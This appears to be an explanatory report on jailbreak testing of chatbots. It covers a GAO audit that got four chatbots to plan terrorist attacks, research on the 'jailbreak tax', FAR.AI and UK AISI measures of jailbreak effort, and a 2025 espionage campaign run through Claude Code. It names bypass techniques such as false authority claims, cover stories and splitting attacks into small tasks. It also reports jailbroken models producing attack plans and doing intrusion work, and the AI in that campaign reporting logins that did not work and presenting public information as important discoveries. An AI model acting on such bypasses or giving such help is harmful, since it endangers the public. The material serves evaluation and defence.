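In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would grade each jailbreak, alert all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a date for disclosure. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people report and how long companies take to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center.

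Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models professionally, so he has an interest in making this work easier. The proposals are modest, though, and none requires anyone to publish a working prompt. Their main weakness is that a clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. It would need strong security and a rule for deleting prompts it no longer needs. Better NDAs also wouldn't protect researchers who never sign one. To protect them, developers would have to extend their safe-harbour promises to people who look for jailbreaks in good faith and report them privately.

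### When the risk outweighs the benefit

The argument that jailbreak tests create misuse risk is convincing for prompts, harmful answers and uncontained agents, but testers can deal with all of these without giving up testing. If they stopped, the weaknesses would remain and criminals would keep looking for them. The harm from a leaked jailbreak also has to be weighed against the chance to fix the weakness, and that chance depends on when the test takes place.

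A developer can use the results of a jailbreak test on a closed model at any time, but results for an open-weight model are most useful before release, while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or decide to keep the weights private. If the results leak at that stage, they do little damage as long as the developer fixes the flaw before releasing the model.

The argument against testing is strongest for a dangerous open-weight model that is already public. Trying known jailbreaks on it is still worthwhile, because companies and governments learn how weak its safeguards are and attackers learn almost nothing new. Spending months developing a powerful new attack is much harder to justify, because the copies in circulation can't be repaired and anyone who obtained the attack could use it on all of them. A tester might still develop one privately to help protect the next model, but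 should not publish the method.

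## What US government investigators got from four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan terrorist attacks. All four chatbots showed some resistance but eventually produced a plan.

GAO released its findings on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It redacted specific results and details of the models to prevent misuse, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). As with the MLCommons benchmark, the public can learn the outcome but not repeat the test.

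The findings may influence legislation. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks.

### How GAO ran the tests

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, an attack with explosives meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It identified the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026 from usage statistics and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It replaced the chatbots' names with letters, so readers cannot tell which chatbot produced which plan.

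The investigators tested each chatbot once. At some point, every chatbot's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past them each time with common techniques and obtained each plan in less than 12 hours. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO then checked whether the plans could work. It worked out with experts which parts it could test safely, did its own research, watched some of the locations and interviewed specialists, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. It found that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked a physical obstacle at the site. GAO still judged that all four chatbots had given enough information to plan and carry out an attack.

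### What four successes out of four can show

The investigators attacked finished products without the companies' knowledge, with whatever classifiers and monitoring the companies were running. They had none of the inside help that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI. Their position was therefore closer to a real attacker's than that of most testers in the earlier cases.

The refusals show that the chatbots could recognise at least some of the requests as dangerous, but they don't show that the chatbots would keep refusing a user who kept trying for an afternoon.

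Four tests are too few to estimate an attack success rate. If the investigators had a 50% chance with each chatbot, they would have succeeded with all four about one time in 16. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO hid the names and gave the chatbots different tasks. The differences between the chatbots may be large, as FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 suggest.

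Neither scenario involved biological weapons, against which several companies have built their strongest safeguards. A chatbot that helps plan an attack on a power station might still block a request about a virus, so extending GAO's results to biology would require a separate test.

GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), published in the month the audit began, had already warned that no current system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The audit added evidence that investigators needed little time to jailbreak popular chatbots, and that specialists found the plans workable.

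### How the companies replied

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so Anthropic may have wanted more detail, such as full transcripts.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and said it continues to improve them. That is a fair point, since the test was published about seven months after it took place. But a newer model isn't necessarily safe. Gray Swan could still sometimes jailbreak Google's Gemini 4 Neon in December.

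OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. In the replies that Mascaro and ABC News report, no company disputes what GAO says its investigators obtained. GAO would have to run the same tests again to find out whether the improvements work.

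### Hours instead of weeks

GAO acknowledges on the web page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information in the plans "wasn't new". The chatbots contributed by assembling it into a workable plan within hours "rather than weeks or months".

This is a claim about uplift, and measuring uplift requires a comparison. GAO's summary of its methods lists prompts, research, surveillance and interviews, but mentions no team that tried to plan the same attacks without AI. The "weeks or months" figure therefore appears to be a judgement rather than a measurement.

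Without a comparison to a team using a search engine, GAO's figure of under 12 hours doesn't show how much time the chatbots saved. They saved a little over three hours if such a team would have needed 15, but nearly all of the time if it would have needed three weeks.

Saving time can be dangerous even when the information is public, because the longer would-be attackers spend on research, the more chances they have to lose interest, make a mistake or attract attention. GAO also points out that AI can fill gaps in the knowledge of less skilled people, some of whom might never have finished a plan on their own.

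But planning is only part of an attack. Someone who saves three weeks of research in a six-month plot still has more than five months of other work, and a chatbot may help much less with obtaining materials or building a device. ABC News mentions real cases that fit this distinction. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, which require little technical skill. Users in Yemen tried to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model and failed. These few cases cannot show how much difference the AI made, but they suggest that how much it helps depends on what the attacker lacks.

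### When a jailbroken answer is wrong

Most jailbreak tests do not have an expert, such as a bomb squad commander, check the answers. Sceptics argue that testers may count an answer as a success when it looks dangerous but would not work.

It is hard to check directly whether a jailbreak makes a model's answers worse. Few people can tell a good weapon design from a bad one, and even if an expert finds that an answer is bad, the model might have given an equally bad one without any safeguards.

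Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They recorded how many of 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and some harder competition problems a model answered correctly. They then made the model refuse these subjects, either by instructing it to or by training it on examples of refusals. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems when instructed to, and 95.5% when trained to.

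The researchers then attacked the model with eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. They defined the loss of accuracy as the "jailbreak tax":

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before the refusals were added − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy before the refusals were added

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answered, so a refusal does not count as a wrong answer. A tax of zero means the attacker gets the model's full accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of up to 91%, which left only about 8 or 9 of every 100 answers correct.

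The text of the paper gives these results for six of the eight kinds of attack on the model that had been instructed to refuse:

| General kind of attack | Accuracy lost by Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| Adding an instruction that cancels the refusals | None |
| Retraining the model to answer | Little |
| Showing the model many examples of answered questions | Little |
| Translating the question | More than 40% on the hardest competition problems |
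| Having another AI rewrite the question along several branching lines | More than 40% on the hardest competition problems |
| Having another AI rewrite the question again and again | More than 80% on the hardest competition problems, and up to 91% on school problems |

In the first row, the attack only cancelled the refusals, and the model did as well as it had before they were added, so adding them had not damaged its ability. The losses in the lower rows must therefore come from the attacks used there, which alter the question or its context more heavily.

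An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost. Showing the model many examples reduced its accuracy only slightly, but got past the refusals on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. The largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

A test that reports only the success rate can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose a model without safeguards answers 90% of questions correctly. One jailbreak works on 90% of requests but has a tax of 80%, so the attacker gets correct answers to about 16% of requests. Another works on only 30% of requests but doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is more useful to the attacker, who gets correct answers to 27% of requests.

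### A test with a model's own safety training

Refusing to do arithmetic is an artificial safeguard, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested a safeguard that a company had built. They rewrote school math problems to be about bombs, drugs and similar subjects while keeping the numbers and the logic. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these problems because of its ordinary safety training.

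The strange wording alone might have confused the model. To rule this out, the researchers wrote a second version of each problem about harmless oddities such as unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. Two of the attacks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the bomb and drug problems, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

In one problem from these tests, a model correctly solved the harmless version and got 20. It refused the version about smuggling. After a jailbreak, it answered in detail but made a mistake in a middle step and got 7. A grader that checked only for refusals would have counted this as a complete success for the attacker.

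The 26% loss is much smaller than the 91% for Llama, and it comes from the more realistic safeguard. The models and problems also differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Nikolić and colleagues also cite an earlier study, AgentHarm, which found that one kind of jailbreak hardly reduced a model's ability to carry out tasks as an agent. Some jailbreaks do make models less capable, but it's not safe to assume that all of them do.

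How much a given jailbreak tax protects people depends on the task. A mathematics answer with one wrong step is usually worthless, but GAO judged the chatbots' plans usable despite their mistakes, since someone on the spot would notice a misplaced road. Mistakes matter more in long technical procedures. If a model gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 95% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right about 36% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers per-step accuracy to 80%, that falls to about 1%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the user can't spot and correct them. The second assumption often holds for novices but often fails for experts.

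### Whether the loss persists in newer models

Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are obsolete, and evidence from later models is mixed. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two disguised attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's (2025) score on hard science questions by 34% and 56%, as calculated with the jailbreak tax formula. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) kept nearly all its usefulness under FAR.AI's jailbreaks.

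One explanation is that the loss depends on how much the safeguards force an attacker to distort the request. A ready-made text that left the request readable worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the attacks on Claude Opus 4 had to disguise it. If this is right, a large loss is partly a sign of good safeguards, and a weakly protected model may not show one, however recent or capable it is.

GAO's tests show that in 2026 four chatbots could produce workable plans after a jailbreak, but they don't show how much better the plans would have been without safeguards.

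Researchers could measure the jailbreak tax on dangerous tasks if they had access to helpful-only models. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers for this access and suggest combining it with tasks such as hacking, where a computer can check whether the answer works. Developers already have such models, so they could give the same dangerous questions to the helpful-only version and the jailbroken public version themselves, and publish the difference in score without the answers.

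### Criminal knowledge or criminal tone

A jailbreak can also produce a convincing answer from a model that lacks the knowledge. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether models know how to commit crimes or only imitate the way criminals talk. They suspected a loop in which a jailbroken model invents something that sounds harmful and a second model, acting as grader, judges it to be real.

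The researchers left out the jailbreaks and wrote questions that require specific knowledge, to separate knowledge from style. They tested whether models had dangerous knowledge, whether they could usefully plan a harmful task, and whether AI graders could judge harmfulness reliably. Jailbreak success rates did not match how much harmful knowledge the models had, and the graders tended to base their verdicts on toxic language.

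AI graders may score a threatening answer without facts higher than a polite and accurate one. This is a serious problem for tests that rely on them, because the polite answer poses the greater deployment risk. A model with a low attack success rate may also still know a lot that is dangerous.

The objection is weaker against GAO's work, which used specialists and visits to the sites instead of an AI grader. It also becomes weaker as models improve. The same jailbreak, with the same success rate, may get answers that only sound expert from a 2025 model and correct answers from its 2026 successor.

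### A laboratory trial with novices

A correct answer may not help a reader who can't use it. A randomised trial can test this by giving AI to only some participants and comparing what each group achieves.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a study of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about uplift than any count of answered questions, because the participants had to do the laboratory work themselves.

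Hong and colleagues' result is also compatible with GAO's findings, because GAO's specialists judged written plans while Hong and colleagues measured practical work. A novice with good instructions can still fail at practical work through clumsiness or inexperience. For example, a chatbot might save someone weeks of reading but still leave them unable to grow cells in a dish.

A trial can find no statistically significant effect even when AI made a real difference. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with about 75 people in each group, one with AI and one without, would miss the effect more than half the time. Even a modest increase in the number of people who can do dangerous biology could matter a great deal.

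The meaning of the result also depends on the safeguards on the participants' models. If the models refused some of the questions, the trial measured the help people get without a jailbreak, and a jailbroken model might have helped more. If the models answered everything, a jailbreak could have added nothing, and the result is direct evidence against the fear that jailbreaks of mid-2025 models would give novices practical laboratory skills. In either case, the trial tested models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026. Later models may give better practical advice, so developers can't rely on this trial to show that their current models are harmless.

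### What to measure besides whether the model answered

A better test would compare three groups of similar people working on the same task. The first would have a search engine and other ordinary tools. The second would also have a chatbot with its safeguards on, and the third would have the same chatbot with a working jailbreak. Testers can't ask volunteers to prepare a real attack, so the task would have to be a harmless one that needs similar skills. Specialists would grade the results without knowing who had used AI, and the testers would record how long each person took.

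In a made-up example, 30% of people complete the task with ordinary tools, 40% with the normal chatbot and 45% with the jailbroken one. The jailbroken chatbot gives an uplift of 15 percentage points over ordinary tools, but 10 of those points come from help that the chatbot gives anyway, so the jailbreak adds only five. The attack success rate could still be 100%, because it measures how often the jailbreak gets an answer, not what people manage to do with it.

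Mascaro describes a test in which a chatbot first refused to give details about an explosive device, and the investigators then got around the refusal. Other parts of an attack plan, like the dates of public events, are ordinary information that a chatbot would give to anyone. Stronger safeguards could make the dangerous details harder to get, but they would do little about the time a planner saves by using a chatbot to gather the ordinary information.

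Trials of this kind are slow and expensive, so a company that releases a new model every few months could not run a large trial for each one. It could run them occasionally and use cheaper tests in between, such as comparing a jailbroken model's accuracy with the helpful-only version's. The next time GAO tests chatbots, it could add a basic comparison at much lower cost by giving a second team the same scenarios, a search engine and 12 hours, and having the same specialists judge that team's plans.

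## How much effort a jailbreak takes, by two independent measures

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Testing only whether someone can break a model therefore gives the same result for almost all of them. The effort required varies much more. Almost anyone can use a jailbreak that takes ten minutes and a text from the internet, but far fewer people can carry out one that requires seven hours of specialist work and a new idea.

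Ease of use is also part of a severity rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating also considers how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do and how widely it works.

FAR.AI measures effort as the money an attacker would spend on a model's API, and UK AISI measures it as the hours its own experts need. The two organisations test separately, though some of their staff have published research together.

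### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) aimed to attack four companies' flagship models under the same conditions. They used each company's API, so the company's own safeguards were running.

The jailbreaks were assembled from 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding a request. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, far too many to test. Software therefore picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

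The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose. The other half asked for technical details that are dangerous regardless of the reason given, so a model could not do well just by refusing requests that sound criminal.

The team then narrowed down the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

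1. Try every attack on 8 requests, and keep those that work on at least half.
2. Try the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and again keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the attacks that are left on all 72 requests. An attack that works on more than three quarters of them counts as a universal jailbreak.

This took several hundred thousand prompts. The table shows the results, along with those from a test in which the team sent each direct request ten times and counted it as answered if any attempt worked.

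| Model | Direct requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

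Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe on direct requests, but attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker's skill also made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of an expert's.

The technical report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain, and neither the random nor the expert attacks included a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

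### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 could be small variations on the same idea. So Timm and colleagues also estimated what an economical attacker would pay. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on 103 requests in total to confirm it is reliable. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes.

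expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

In a made-up example, each attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in ten passes the quick check. The attacker makes 8 attempts with every candidate and another 95 with each one that passes, an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the expected cost is 50 × 17.5 × $0.05, or about $44. If the correction for overlap among successful candidates is 2, the cost rises to about $88.

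By this method, the cost ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks for Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and roughly $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The models stayed in the same order under every setting the team tried, but the order of the domains changed. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four domains that had a price by the second method. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than any single dollar figure.

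The price of a jailbreak also depends on what the company charges for its API. If SpaceXAI halved its fees, Grok would cost half as much to jailbreak, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

Grading errors probably make the models look safer than they are. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. Compared with human reviewers, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones, and 33% in biology. If the 33% miss rate applied to every biology jailbreak, one that worked on every request would score 67% and not count as universal. The graders may be more accurate on the strongest jailbreaks, but the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

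The team did not check whether the answers were correct. It cites 2026 research that found the accuracy lost through jailbreaking disappears as models become more capable.

### UK AISI's expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures how long the institute's experts took to find universal jailbreaks in models released in 2024 and 2025. The institute counts a jailbreak only if it reliably gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

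| What the institute compared | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier model) | More than 7 hours (later model) |
| Recent models from two companies, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Two ways of releasing a model | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (well-defended closed model) |

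The first row shows the best-known result. The testers broke the earlier model with an already public jailbreak, which worked on 98% of requests. For the later model, they had to invent a complex new attack, which worked on 89%. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called the improvement in safeguards "huge strides".

Xander Davies, who works on these tests at UK AISI, was more cautious. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he called the hours "a pretty rough metric" and said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The hours are therefore hard to compare over time. If the testers became faster between the two models, the safeguards improved by more than the figures suggest.

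The differences between domains reflect where companies have spent their effort. Some classifiers detect only biological misuse, so a model may be much better defended against a question about a virus than one about fraud. FAR.AI's later results fit this pattern. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked most direct requests about biology before the model wrote anything, but Gemini's filters blocked almost none in the other domains.

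The UK AI Security Institute found little evidence that more capable models are harder to trick, even though they might be expected to understand better what the user wants. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition on the security of AI agents. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Because the competition focused on agents, the result may not carry over exactly to questions about weapons. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much a company invests in its safeguards.

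Later models support this conclusion. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* reported that Grok 4.5 was the most capable model its developer had entered in the ranking, but scored only 45 for security, down from 70 for Grok 4.3. Claude Fable 5 came first for both capability and security. F5 sells security products, but its ranking agrees with FAR.AI's on which of these models is strongest and which is weakest.

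### The institute's results from 2026

By late November 2026, UK AISI had not listed a second trends report among its posts, so its newer figures come from tests of individual models. In April, its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every such request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version.

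The six-hour figure is for cyber, while the seven-hour figure from 2025 is for biology, the best-defended domain, so the slightly lower number doesn't mean that safeguards got worse. Six hours may well be an improvement, because a jailbreak outside biology could take as little as ten minutes in 2025.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites Anthropic's report that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

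FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. It tested GPT-5.5 about two months after UK AISI did, and the companies may have fixed the weaknesses in between. FAR.AI also searched differently from UK AISI, using only attacks that it wrote in advance and never changed in response to the model's answers.

### What a failed search proves

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is

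(1 − p)^n

At 95% confidence, the highest success rate consistent with n failures in n attempts is the rate p at which the chance of all n failing is 5%. This rate is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

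FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 attacks on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, so by the same rule up to 0.3% of the possible combinations of building blocks could be universal jailbreaks. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The figure of $14,000 comes from this rule too. When a search finds nothing, the number of candidates per success is unknown, so the cost formula can't be used directly. FAR.AI therefore assumes the highest success rate that the failed search still allows and calculates what an attacker would pay at that rate. The result was $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. This figure largely reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tested. If the team had tested ten times as many without success, it would have been about ten times higher for the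 same models.

The $14,200 is a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on the average cost to an attacker, though FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. A lucky attacker could spend much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent half of that would succeed about 39% of the time.

The rule of three works reasonably well for FAR.AI's random search, because software drew the attacks from a fixed collection without learning from the results. It does not work for a person who learns from each refusal, because each attempt depends on earlier ones and later attempts are more likely to succeed. The person can also invent an attack outside the collection, and failed combinations of old techniques would reveal little about a new one, however many were tried.

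Other tests suggest that this matters for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising the requests in a fixed way almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, 2.7% of single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 24.7% of attacks that continued over several messages. A good result against single messages therefore does not guarantee a good result against persistent attacks, although Cisco sells AI security products and some models in its test resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages.

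FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's classifiers may have caught some of the requests the model didn't refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%.

UK AISI's testers spent six hours on GPT-5.5, which would cost $1,200 if an expert charged $200 an hour. That leaves out the years they spent building their skills and tools, but someone who already had both could find a jailbreak for much less than the $14,000 a random search would cost.

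### The minimal standard

FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which are expensive to run at scale. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was not the hardest possible test. The aim was to set a minimum that every advanced model should meet.

FAR.AI calls this minimum the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no jailbreak that is known, or easy to find by combining the building blocks, reliably gets the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak in the test, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

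Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A model that fails can be broken with techniques that other companies already block, so its developer can hardly argue that the problem is unsolvable. An adaptive attack may still break a passing model within hours, as happened with Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI itself says that a pass does not certify a model as secure.

FAR.AI recommends that developers use defence-in-depth to meet the standard. They can monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals, filter requests and answers separately, and train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They should also test combinations of jailbreaks, because a model that resists each technique alone may fail against several at once. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

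A developer could try to pass by training its model on the published techniques without making it more robust in general. FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks private, which makes this harder. The test also includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. This is a practical concern, since CNAS reports that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests.

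Grok's later results suggest that a company can improve quickly. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third for security in an undated ranking that includes newer models. Its score of 93 is more than twice Grok 4.5's. A buyer relying on FAR.AI's July results would have an outdated picture of Grok by the end of the year.

### What the price and the hours leave out

FAR.AI's price covers API fees but not the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say it assumes an attacker who already has their tools. Someone who had to build them would pay more. UK AISI's count of expert hours leaves out computing costs, which matter more as testers automate their searches. An automated attack could run all night and add only a few minutes to that count.

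Both measures describe the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which is much greater than the effort needed to copy a published one. Attackers who save a jailbreak can also reuse it without searching again. A model that took seven hours to break in a private test could take ten minutes to break a week later if the jailbreak leaked.

Account bans work in the opposite direction. FAR.AI's economical attacker sends a stream of requests about weapons, many of which fail, and then up to 95 more to confirm each promising candidate. A company that monitors its service should notice this long before the attacker finishes. OpenAI also says it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly. The cost formula leaves out lost accounts and the time needed to open new ones, so $58 may be too low for a closely monitored service, though it would be more accurate for one that rarely checks.

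### Attackers can choose the weakest model

FAR.AI argues that security across the industry depends on the weakest advanced model that people can reach, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. Even if Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break in July 2026, an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 would still have paid about $58.

This argument supports testing every company's models in the same way, because a developer that tests only its own models cannot tell how easily an attacker could switch to another company's. It also limits what a good jailbreak result proves about deployment risk, since a company can show that its own model is unlikely to help an attacker but not that the attacker will fail.

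The argument has less force when the weaker model can't do the job. An attacker who needs the best available help with hacking gains little from a model that fails halfway through. The comparison should therefore be with whichever sufficiently capable model takes the least effort to jailbreak, which may differ by task.

Weaker models catch up, however. UK AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Once an open-weight model can do what an attacker wants, the attacker can download it and remove its safeguards, so closed models' defences no longer matter for that task.

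The UK AI Security Institute accepts that it will be very hard to protect every model that develops dangerous capabilities. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a dangerous capability exists but most attackers cannot yet use it cheaply. During those months, software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare. This is a good reason to protect the most capable models first, but the buffer lasts only if all of them are protected, because if even one can be jailbroken for $58, attackers have cheap access to everything that model can do.

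Attackers can also use a published ranking to choose which model to try. FAR.AI withheld the details of its successful jailbreaks and showed the companies an unredacted report before publication, but it named the weakest models and gave their prices. An attacker could have learned much the same by trying four chatbots in an afternoon, but buyers and regulators had no easy way to compare them. The ranking probably helps defenders more than attackers, especially if it leads the lowest-ranked companies to improve.

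## What real attackers did in the 2025 cyber espionage campaign

Professional testers carried out the attacks described so far, but in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected real attackers. A group that the company links to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, a tool that lets the Claude model write and run programs, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

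### A cover story and many small tasks

The operators got past Claude's refusal training partly by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen login worked, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copies had no access to the wider plan.

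Neither of the attackers' methods was new. FAR.AI's toolkit includes false claims of authority, and government testers used split-up requests against Anthropic's biology classifiers in the same year.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or deciding which data to take. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, collected logins, searched stolen databases and wrote up the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The group relied mainly on free, publicly available security tools.

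Claude also slowed the group down by reporting logins that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. These mistakes could be a form of the jailbreak tax, but models also make things up in ordinary work, and Anthropic gives no comparison with an honest user's results.

The length and intensity of the attack eventually exposed the group. At the attack's peak, Claude handled thousands of requests, at several operations per second. If each request independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who sent 50 requests would raise at least one alarm about 5% of the time, while one who sent 5,000 would do so more than 99% of the time. A more patient group might have gone undetected for longer. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over ten days and notified affected organisations.

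### Doubts about the account

Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it appeared, mainly because the company had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or traces of malicious files, that other defenders could use to check it. The report also names no victims, so the public has only Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and what they achieved.

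The 80 to 90% figure is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic bases it on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but does not define a unit of "tactical work". The figure also seems to leave out the human work of building the attack software, which may have taken much longer than running it. Anthropic had mixed incentives in reporting the incident, which was embarrassing but which it also uses to argue that defenders need AI like Claude.

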